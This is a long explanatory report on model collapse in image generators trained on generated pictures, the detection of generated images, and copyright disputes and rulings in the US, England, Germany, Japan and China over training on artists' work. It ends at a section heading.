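Suppose a person draws a fox on a tablet, and a generator produces a file that matches it in every pixel. A developer gives both files the same caption and trains one copy of a model on each, with the same settings and random noise. The two models end up with identical parameters because the training software uses the pixels, the caption and the noise, none of which shows who made the picture.

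A human-drawn image and a machine-made one may differ in legal status, and the developer may owe something to the person who drew the first. But origin can affect what a model learns only if it affects what the images contain or how common each kind of image is. In practice it often affects both. *LPM* (2026), which describes a video-restoration model, reports that its developers removed generated images from the training data because many had overly smooth surfaces and too little fine, random detail. An airbrushed human illustration might have the same fault.

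### How a style disappears

The proportions of a set can change even if every generated picture is flawless. Imagine a collection of 20 drawings, of which 2 look like woodcuts. A model learns these proportions perfectly and generates 20 new pictures, each with a 10% chance of being a woodcut. A second model trains only on those 20 pictures, generates 20 more for a third model, and so on. The chance that a new set has no woodcuts is

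$$P(\text{none})=(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the share of woodcuts in the previous set and $N$ is the number of pictures. For the first generated set this is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. By the second, the chance that the woodcuts have gone is about 26%. They can't come back, because no later model has an example to learn from. If the process continues for long enough, one style takes over completely, and there is a 90% chance that it won't be the woodcuts.

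A larger collection is less likely to miss a style by chance if that style makes up a fixed share of pictures, but it can still miss the rarest styles. If a set would contain three pictures in some style on average, there is about a 5% chance that it will contain none, whether it has a thousand pictures or a billion.

Real generators also tend to favour common features, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found in models that were beginning to memorise. If each model made woodcuts 20% less often than they appeared in its training data, a woodcut style with 150 pictures would fall to about 120 after one round and 96 after two. Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs at least 112 pictures to imitate a style, so a model could lose this one even with 96 examples left.

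### Early experiments on images

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, 2024) studied it by training a series of image models, each from scratch. They used 70,000 photographs of faces with StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, and 60,000 handwritten digits with a diffusion model.

When each model trained only on pictures made by the previous model, the results became less realistic and less varied. StyleGAN2 left a faint cross-hatched pattern on its pictures of faces, and the pattern grew stronger with each generation. Settings that favour quality over variety kept the pictures realistic but made them lose variety faster. The researchers point out that people also favour quality over variety when they keep only their best generated pictures.

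Keeping the original images in every training set only slowed the decline, but adding enough new real images each time stopped it. New images help because they can reintroduce a style that the previous model had lost. In the woodcut example, if half of each set of 20 consists of new images from the original source, there is a 65% chance that at least one of those ten is a woodcut.

Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 900 faces, retrained it on them, made 900 more with the retrained model, and repeated this for five rounds. In other runs they mixed generated faces with real photographs. Every mixture led to badly distorted faces by the fifth round, even one with 30 generated faces and 870 real ones. A model retrained only on real faces did not deteriorate.

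Matching the colours of the generated faces to real photographs did not help, and neither did replacing the worst faces. The damage also affected images from unrelated prompts, such as one for a dog walker in a field of sunflowers. The researchers then retrained one damaged model on real photographs for five more rounds, which repaired some of its faces but not others.

Bad luck in sampling cannot explain this result, because 870 real photographs should have kept most features in the set. Something in the generated pictures was probably responsible, although the researchers could not identify it. The test involved repeated fine-tuning on a few hundred faces, which is very unlike pre-training, so the result is more relevant to someone who trains an adapter on its own output than to a developer with a billion images.

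### Keeping the real data

Many early experiments discarded the old data after each round of training. Collections of web images usually grow instead, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding to the old data with replacing it. The experiments used language models, a diffusion model that predicts the shapes of molecules, and a simple image generator trained on celebrity faces.

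When generated faces replaced the earlier ones, the generator eventually produced almost the same face every time. When the researchers kept all the earlier faces and added the new ones, the error grew much more slowly and the results still varied in obvious ways, such as gender. But glasses and accessories disappeared. This is a milder version of the woodcut problem, and it happened even though the real photographs stayed in the training set.

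Their proof for simple linear models helps explain why adding works better. If each round replaces the data, every round adds about the same amount of squared error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the new data from round $i$ make up only about $1/i$ of the total, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$. The sum

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\cdots$$

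never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. The real data matter as well as the size of the set. If the set grows at the same rate but contains only generated data, the terms shrink only as $1/i$, and the total error keeps rising slowly without limit.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a decline that levels off counts as collapse. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' tests, which kept the real faces and added generated ones, FID doubled by the fifth model and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that adding data avoids collapse, because the decline had stopped.

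Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers throwing away their real data, which developers have no reason to do. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so the review is not neutral, but it treats the loss of rare data as a serious threat. That loss could affect an illustrator with an unusual style even if a model's average error had stopped rising.

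Avoiding collapse is also a lower standard than matching a model trained on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating generated data produced a worse model than using real data alone. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) similarly distinguishes limiting the decline from preventing it. No method had then completely prevented it without outside information, such as a check on which generated examples to keep.

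### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that diffusion models retrained on their own pictures gradually shifted from producing new images to copying their training data. This happened because each generated set was less varied than the one before, and so easier to memorise. Choosing more varied pictures for the next round, almost the opposite of keeping the most attractive ones, greatly reduced the problem.

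*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows mathematically that models can drift from the real data even without chance errors in sampling. Stopping the denoising process slightly early is enough to cause this drift, because small errors build up over repeated training.

Training on generated data does not always create a loop, however. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if the data come from a model that learned only from stable sources. A developer who trains once on pictures from a fixed generator is in roughly this position. The new model may inherit the generator's faults, but they do not keep growing.

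Counting images by label can hide the loss of a rare kind of image. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained small models for six rounds on pictures of clothing and accessories, mixing in fresh real images and deliberately distorting some of the generated ones. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had moved other items into the "bag" category and made real bags less typical. A developer who counted pictures tagged "woodcut" could miss a similar loss of typical woodcuts.

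### Generated material that developers add on purpose

Developers routinely pair machine-written captions with pictures from other sources. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists recaptioning as a step in preparing 1.2 billion images. Such captions can omit rare information, such as Snoopy's name, which BLIP-2 left out of its caption for him. A caption model that wrote "black and white illustration" for every woodcut would make the style harder to request, even though every woodcut remained in the data.

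Synthetic images help most when they provide something the existing data lack. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes adding synthetic images of text to teach the model uncommon characters, mixed languages and different fonts. Ordinary software can draw a rare Chinese character correctly from a font file as many times as the developers want, which makes the character more common in the training data.

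Images from another model can help too, although it is harder to tell how much. *Diff-Aid* (2026) describes training a small add-on for the image generator FLUX on real images and output from two generators. FLUX alone scored 10.42 on a measure that predicts people's preferences, and the add-on raised this to 10.74. Leaving weaker pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 out of the training data raised the score slightly further, to 10.84.

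Real images can also be worse for a particular purpose. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model on different datasets after removing every picture that any of four safety classifiers had flagged. The model still produced unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time after training on synthetic images, and 23.1% after training on real ones. This shows that the better source depends on what the developer wants, though it does not show that synthetic images produce better drawings.

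LongCat-Image's developers built a detector to remove generated images from their training data after finding that even a small fraction gave the results a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that the developers later used the detector in training to reward pictures that looked real. Adobe and the developers of Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation added generated images on purpose. These choices are compatible if the generated pictures differ in quality or the developers have different goals, since a glossy surface is a bigger problem in a photograph than in a diagram.

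### The yellow tint

Many people have blamed the yellowish tint of ChatGPT's images on training with generated pictures. In late March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator based on its GPT-4o model. Within hours, users were filling social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, according to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*. Johnston's *Anime Studios Are Finally Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes a popular theory that there were so many of these pictures that their warm colours spread to later AI images, but it gives no evidence for the theory.

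The dates rule out the theory as an explanation of the original tint. Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow* lists complaints about yellow pictures on 28 and 29 March, days after the Ghibli craze began. Pictures that users made with OpenAI's finished model could not have been in its training data. The Ghibli explanation appeared a month later, in a post on X on 29 April.

In *GPT-ImgEval*, an early study of the model, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) also noticed that it favoured yellow, orange and warm light. They suggested that the training data might have an uneven mix of colours, or that the model might have learned a preference for this look. Warm photographs, old paintings and human-drawn animation could all have contributed, but the researchers did not test any of these explanations. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes the tint as specific to ChatGPT.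 If contaminated web data had caused it, other developers' models would probably show it too, because those developers collect pictures from the same web.

Repeated editing could make the tint stronger without any further training. Yan and colleagues found that the model redrew the whole picture even when a user wanted to change only a small part, which could alter the colours elsewhere. If each new version came out slightly warmer, the picture would look yellower with every edit.

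Ghibli-style pictures could still have affected a later model. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of the model, one with those pictures and one without, and compare the colours they produced for the same prompts. Yellow images from the later model would not show this on their own, because the developers might have trained it on the same warm-coloured pictures as the earlier model.

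### How many generated pictures are on the web

Generated images were already in web collections before Stable Diffusion became popular. Alemohammad and colleagues found examples in LAION-5B from several earlier generators, including StyleGAN and the first DALL-E. They did not measure how common these images were.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the best recent survey, covers text. It sampled more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimates that about 24% contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones. There appears to be no comparable estimate for images, and the text figure is a poor substitute because a page with AI-written text may contain only photographs. Still, the differences between sites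 suggest that the share of generated images in a training set could depend heavily on where the developer collects its images.

Developers can use a detector to look for generated images. Yan and colleagues tested seven detectors on images from GPT-4o and found accuracies from 73.8% to 99.6%. The table below applies three of these rates, rounded, to a made-up collection of a billion images, 10% of them generated. Its figures hold if a detector is equally accurate on real and generated images.

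| Detector accuracy | Generated images left | Real images removed by mistake | Generated share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 22 million | 198 million | 3.0% |
| 95% | 5 million | 45 million | 0.6% |
| 99.6% | 0.4 million | 3.6 million | 0.04% |

Even the weakest of these detectors removes most of the generated pictures, but it also removes 198 million real ones. If it tends to misclassify smooth digital painting as AI output, it could remove a large share of the human drawings the developer wanted to keep. Detectors may also do worse on images from newer generators.

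Checking for hidden watermarks causes fewer mistakes of this kind, but it misses generated images that don't have one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested OpenAI's check for SynthID, a watermark that software can read but people cannot see. The check identified 36 of 200 pictures from GPT-Image-2 and flagged none of the real pictures. Most of the generated pictures apparently had no watermark because OpenAI was still introducing it when people made them.

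Because detectors miss some AI-generated images, HunyuanImage 3.0's developers also discarded whole sources if too many of the images in them seemed to be generated, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. But this could exclude the work of every human illustrator on an art site that had filled up with AI images.

### When human origin is a useful guide

Knowing that people drew a set of pictures is most useful as a sign of variety when a developer knows little else about the set. A million drawings by 100,000 people will probably include many habits, mistakes and subjects that vary from person to person. A million pictures from one generator depend on the same parameters, and users often choose the ones that fit current taste. If the generator draws hands badly or rarely produces empty backgrounds, collecting more of its output won't correct that.

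The number of drawings in a studio's archive is a poor guide to their variety, because animators work hard to make a character look the same in every shot. Forty thousand such drawings may teach a model less about unusual poses than a few hundred generated views that an animator has checked and corrected. In Alemohammad and colleagues' mathematical simulations, generated examples were most useful when there was little real data. As the amount of real data grew, the ratio of generated to real examples that a model could use without harm fell.

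A fair test of whether human drawings train a model better would compare two equally large sets of images, one drawn by people and one generated by a model, matched for subject, style, captions and image quality. The collapse experiments did not do this. Their real images were mostly photographs and handwritten digits, and the generated sets also differed from them in variety and visible faults.

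## Copyright claims over training on artists' work

A picture file has the same effect on a model whether or not the developer had permission to train on it. Copyright owners who object to an image model can challenge the copying done during training, the trained model itself, or particular pictures it produces, and a court may rule differently on each.

Suppose a developer downloads an illustrator's drawing of a heron, stores it and trains on it. These steps clearly copy the drawing, so the dispute is over whether the law excuses the copying. The developer then publishes the model. If its parameters count as a copy of the drawing, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even in a country where no training happened. Later, a user asks for a heron at dusk. If the model draws a different bird, the illustrator probably has no claim over that picture, though she may still object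 to the training. If it redraws her heron, she may have a claim even if the training was lawful.

### Why style is free and characters are not

Copyright covers the particular way someone has expressed an idea, but not the idea or the method. A style, such as thick outlines with flat colour, is closer to a method, because an artist can use it for many different pictures. If the first cartoonist to draw that way had owned the look, later cartoonists would have needed permission to use it.

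Style can still help prove that someone copied a particular picture. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal court in New York ruled that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker*, a comic view of the world from Manhattan. The poster repeated the cover's layout and many details of its buildings, as well as its sketchy line. The judge treated style as one ingredient of expression. A different scene in the same style would probably not have infringed.

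Copyright can protect a character separately from any one drawing of it. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a dispute over full-size replicas of the Batmobile, a US appeals court set out a test for this protection and found that the Batmobile met it. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, remain recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Under this test, a model's drawing of a famous character in a new pose can infringe even if it matches no single training picture.

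The person who drew a character often doesn't own the copyright in it. Under US law, the copyright in an employee's drawings normally belongs to the employer from the start, so the studio, not its animators, can sue over them. A fan who draws a studio's character without permission may have no copyright in the drawing.

An owner must also show that the defendant copied the work, because two people can make similar pictures independently. In a claim about a model's output, the owner can show that the model had a chance to copy the work if it was in the training data. The copying need not be deliberate. In 1976 a US court ruled that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in an older song by copying it without realising.

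### The four fair-use factors

US copyright law has no specific exception for training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that requires courts to weigh four factors together.

| Factor | What a court asks | How it may apply to drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Does the new use have a different purpose, and is it commercial? | Developers point to the learning of general patterns, and artists to the pictures sold at the end |
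| Nature of the work | Is the work creative or mainly factual? | Usually favours artists |
| Amount used | How much did the defendant copy, and was that much necessary? | Training uses whole pictures, but users may never receive them |
| Effect on the market | Would this kind of use harm the market for the work? | The main dispute |

Courts call a use "transformative" if it adds something new with a different purpose. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court made this harder to show when the new work serves the same purpose as the original. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, as Goldsmith might have licensed her photograph. The Court held that the portrait's new style alone did not make that use fair.

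Two judges in the same California court applied these factors to language models in June 2025 and reached partly conflicting conclusions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, and the authors did not claim that any output copied their books. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, whatever the company did with the books later.

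Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). It came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement covered far fewer than seven million books partly because it included only those with a registered copyright. Few illustrators register every drawing, so a similar settlement over pictures could leave out most of them.

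Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit thirteen authors had brought over the language model Llama. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria did not treat this as decisive, because the company's ultimate purpose was training. He ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had little evidence that Llama had harmed their sales. He also wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal, and that better evidence could have changed the result.

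### Whether flooding a market counts as harm

Chhabria's main concern was market dilution. A model trained on novels can produce so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer, even if none of the generated novels copies theirs. The same could happen to illustrators. A magazine that once paid an illustrator $600 for a picture can now generate fifty versions for a few dollars, so she loses the job even if none of them looks like her work.

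Alsup rejected this argument in *Bartz*. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and said copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person quickly produce countless competing works.

The two judges disagree about what kind of loss matters. Alsup thinks the harm has to come from buyers receiving a substitute for the author's own expression. On that view, if anyone is free to use a style, losing work to a rival who uses it is ordinary competition. Chhabria thinks losing work to a rival product can count if the developer copied the author's work to build it. In a May 2025 report on training, the US Copyright Office took the broader view, while acknowledging that courts had little experience with it. The Office added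 that imitating an artist's style could contribute to the harm even though copyright doesn't protect the style.

Dilution is also hard to prove for one artist at a time. Dai and Gifford found that removing a single source from a small model's training data usually changes an output very little. A developer could argue that its model would have flooded the market even if it had not been trained on a particular illustrator's drawings. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that courts should also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Leaving out every illustrator's work would probably have a much larger effect, so this wider test could help the artists.

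Copyright owners also claim that they lost fees developers should have paid for training. Both Californian judges rejected this because almost any unlicensed use involves an unpaid fee, so automatically counting that fee as harm would leave little room for fair use. The rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance (2026) argues, in a brief opposing OpenAI, that licensing markets for training now exist and that harm to them should count. This argument is stronger for pictures than it was a few years ago, because companies such as Shutterstock now sell licences to train on them.

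### The appeal ruling in *Ross*

The first US appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Ross was a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns a rival service, Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries that explain points of law in court opinions.

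A contractor for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. It used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the trial judge found that it had clearly copied 2,243 headnotes. Ross's software learned which passages answered a question, then gave users passages from public court opinions. It did not generate text or show users the headnotes.

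In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected Ross's fair use defense. He decided the first and fourth fair use factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. The court also called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

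The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where many of the important generative AI cases are. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected other parties to test its reasoning almost immediately.

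Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rightsholders' side. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to knowledge, argues the opposite in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The group believes the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect a text if its idea can be expressed in very few ways. That objection would rarely help a developer who had copied drawings, because a subject such as a heron can be drawn in many ways.

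Mills goes further, reporting that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's opening statement of its holding is narrower and rests on Ross's similar purpose and direct competition. An image generator only partly fits that description. A company that trains on stock photographs and sells pictures to the same advertisers competes directly with the photographers, but its model also makes new pictures, which Ross's software did not.

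The next important ruling could come from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that dozens of outside groups and individuals asked in late October to file briefs. Midjourney and the video company Runway, which also face copyright suits, supported OpenAI and Microsoft in a joint brief about the public benefits of training. A group of copyright professors and a group of AI start-ups supported the plaintiffs. The judge had not ruled on fair use by the end of October.

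### Cases over pictures and video

*Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in California in January 2023, was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed, including the theory that the models themselves contain copies of the artists' work. He decided only that the claims were plausible enough to investigate.

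The hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial has moved twice in 2026, first to 17 February 2027 and then, under an order of 28 September, to 29 September 2027. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), it will also cover whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group. There is no trial date. The judge wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays.

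The artists also have a trademark claim against Midjourney. They say it implied that thousands of artists endorsed its product when it used a list of their names to promote the styles its model could imitate. Trademark law protects names and marks that customers use to identify where a product comes from, so an artist may have a claim over the use of her name even though copyright gives her none over her style.

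In a more recent case that tests the boundary between a style and a work, EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. In October 2026 all but Hugging Face asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports their arguments that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs share only a photographic "look" with its photographs. Even if they are right about the look, EVOX could still have a claim over the training.

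Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Their complaints include generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek, so the studios do not have to persuade a court to protect a style. They still have to address fair use and the fact that users write the prompts.

Midjourney has asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it is liable for contributing to others' infringement. It relies on the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox*, which limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. Midjourney's request would not remove the claim that Midjourney itself copied the studios' work.

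An order of 29 September 2026, described in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), requires Midjourney to give the studios' outside lawyers and experts all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Midjourney must include the captions and put a complete copy in cloud storage that those lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out.

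Midjourney's public documents do not name any of its training datasets. With access to the training data, the studios' experts can count how often a character appears and check whether the pictures are film frames, fan drawings or photographs of toys. Film frames would support a claim that Midjourney copied the films. Fan drawings and photographs of toys would raise different ownership questions, but they could still explain how the model learned the character.

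Midjourney is also seeking evidence from the studios about their own use of AI. In June 2026 a judge ordered them to provide some information but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported in July that the company was still pressing for more. Evidence that the studios used similar models could make it harder for them to argue that such training is unfair, but it would not give Midjourney permission to use their characters.

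Getty Images claims that Stability AI copied more than 12 million of its photographs. It spent over two years in a Delaware court, mostly arguing about whether that court could hear the case. In August 2025 it withdrew the suit and sued again in California. Its US case includes the claim about training that it dropped in England.

Some claims depend on how a developer got the data. YouTube creators allege that ByteDance took millions of videos to train its video models. A federal judge has let their case continue, finding it plausible that ByteDance bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Such a claim could succeed even if training on the videos was fair use.

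US law also restricts removing copyright information, such as an artist's name, from a work. In August 2026, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from art used for training, but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

### Whether a model contains copies

English and German courts gave apparently opposite answers to this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

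During the trial of its English case against Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI had blocked the prompts at issue. The remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself, which people in the United Kingdom could download.

English law prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making it in the United Kingdom would have involved infringement. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be something intangible, such as software. But she ruled that it must contain or have once contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's parameters had never contained one, even though the training computers had handled Getty's photographs. She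 later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of the model sometimes put marks like Getty's on their pictures. A watermark that reappears in an output shows that the training affected that output, but does not mean the model contains the whole photograph.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court considered the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts could make OpenAI's models reproduce much of the lyrics. The court ruled that the models contained copies, even though the words were present only as numerical parameters, because the reproduced passages were too long to be coincidences. It also ruled that the outputs infringed copyright and that OpenAI was responsible for them, rather than users who had entered simple prompts. The judgment was not final.

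The courts applied different laws and considered different evidence. The models in the Munich case produced recognisable lyrics, whereas Getty did not argue in London that the model stored its photographs. Neither ruling excludes the possibility that a model contains copies of some training images but not others. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found only 109 copies in their 2023 search of Stable Diffusion. On the Munich court's reasoning, the model could contain those 109 images without containing the rest of its training data.

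The artists in *Andersen* cite a statement by Stability AI's former chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. Taken literally, that is a 50,000-fold reduction. Two gigabytes shared equally among two billion images would leave one byte for each, too little to store even one colour pixel in the usual format. But the model could use far more of its space on a few repeated images, so it could still contain some copies. Under the Copyright Office report's approach, copying similarly depends on whether the model has kept a substantial amount of protected expression from a particular work.

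### Data mining in Germany

European Union law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which means automatically analysing them for patterns. Research organisations can do this for scientific research. Anyone else can do it with works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which had downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency to check whether the image matched its description. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the research exception covered the copy. The regional appeal court agreed in December 2025, ruled that the general exception applied as well, and allowed a further appeal.

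The stock agency's terms prohibited automated use, but they were written in ordinary language. The lower court had suggested that ordinary language might be enough, but the appeal court ruled that Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a reservation in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The result could be different for a recent copy, since language models can now read ordinary terms of use. An illustrator who posts on an art site may also depend on the site's owner to add a suitable reservation.

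The case concerned a copy made to build a dataset, not to train an image generator. The Munich court accepted that the data-mining exception could cover copies made for analysis, but not lyrics that users could extract from a model. A developer could therefore lawfully collect a picture in Germany and still infringe copyright by releasing a model that had memorised it.

### Japan's Article 30-4

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets people use a work as far as necessary if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. It explicitly covers data analysis and applies to businesses as well as researchers. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. A developer can therefore use manga to teach a model what a raincoat looks like without the artists' permission.

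According to guidance that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published in 2024, the exception does not apply if part of the purpose is to reproduce the creative expression in the training works. It would probably not cover someone who trains an adapter on one manga so that it will draw the manga's characters. It could cover training to imitate only a style, though a small set of works by one artist may share protected details as well as a style.

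The exception also does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The agency gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency does not normally treat competition from pictures that share only a style as unreasonable harm, a view nearly opposite to Chhabria's. Courts do not have to follow its guidance.

The exception for training does not cover infringing outputs. In Japan, as in the United States, the copyright owner must show that the output is similar to the work and was copied from it. The agency thinks courts can normally presume copying if the work was in the training data, even if the user had never seen the work.

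In a letter dated 27 October 2025, CODA, a Japanese association that fights piracy of films, anime and other works abroad, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' work without permission. Its members include Studio Ghibli and Toei Animation. CODA also asked OpenAI to respond sincerely to members' complaints about videos made with Sora 2. It objected to OpenAI's policy of letting owners opt out, arguing that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand.

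CODA's argument is strong for videos that reproduce a member's characters but less certain for training, where Article 30-4 often removes the need for permission. CODA argued that copying during training may infringe when the model produces specific works or close imitations of them. Such outputs could be evidence that the developer wanted the model to reproduce those works, though one resemblance would be weak evidence. A Japanese court also might not apply Japanese law to training done elsewhere. CODA's letter was a request, so it settled none of these points.

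### What the rulings turned on

The table includes a Chinese case in which the pictures were made with a LoRA adapter. Users of a Hangzhou company's platform had trained adapters on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and shared the adapters there. Courts ruled in 2024 that the company had contributed to infringement because it should have known about such a famous character and had failed to take reasonable precautions.

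| Ruling | Result | What it mainly turned on |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* (US) | Training fair, pirate library not | How the developer obtained the books, and the lack of any claim over outputs |
| *Kadrey* (US) | Training fair on the evidence presented | What comes out, and the lack of evidence that it reduced sales |
| *Ross* (US) | Training not fair | Human choices in the headnotes, and the competing product |
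| *Getty v. Stability AI* (England) | Model not an infringing copy | What the model contains |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | Lyrics copied in the models and outputs | What comes out |
| *Kneschke v. LAION* (Germany) | Downloading lawful | How and why LAION made the copy, and how the owner reserved the rights |
| Ultraman (China) | Platform liable | Who owns the character, and what comes out |

Of these cases, only *Ross* required the judges to examine closely whether people had made creative choices. Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the public court opinions to be protected by copyright. The court disagreed, because editors had to choose what each headnote would cover and how to describe it. Most drawings would pass this test easily. A picture made entirely by a model might have no copyright under US law, in which case the person who generated it could not bring the same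 claim.

Once a work is protected, the right to sue usually depends more on who owns the copyright than on who made the work. Disney can sue over a protected character even if every animator who first drew it has died, while a living animator who drew the same character as an employee has no copyright to enforce.

### Ghibli-style pictures

Many of the Ghibli-style pictures that people made with OpenAI's image generator in March 2025 were redrawn family photographs. A picture with soft colours and round faces probably did not infringe Ghibli's copyright if it did not copy a particular frame or character. A picture that put Totoro beside the family would be much more likely to infringe, because Totoro is a distinctive character. Either picture could also infringe the copyright in the family photograph if someone other than the user took it and did not agree to its use.

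Ghibli-style pictures do not show whether OpenAI trained on Ghibli's films, since a model could learn much of the look from fan drawings. A copyright claim over the training would need evidence of what copies OpenAI made and where it got them. In the United States, the claim would then depend on whether the copying was fair use, and the owner of the films might argue that the many Ghibli-style pictures had harmed its market. The people who drew the frames could bring that claim only if they owned the rights.

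OpenAI's policy at the time was to refuse requests for the style of a living individual artist but allow broader studio styles. Copyright law does not protect either kind of style.

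## Authorship of the output, and what must be said about origin

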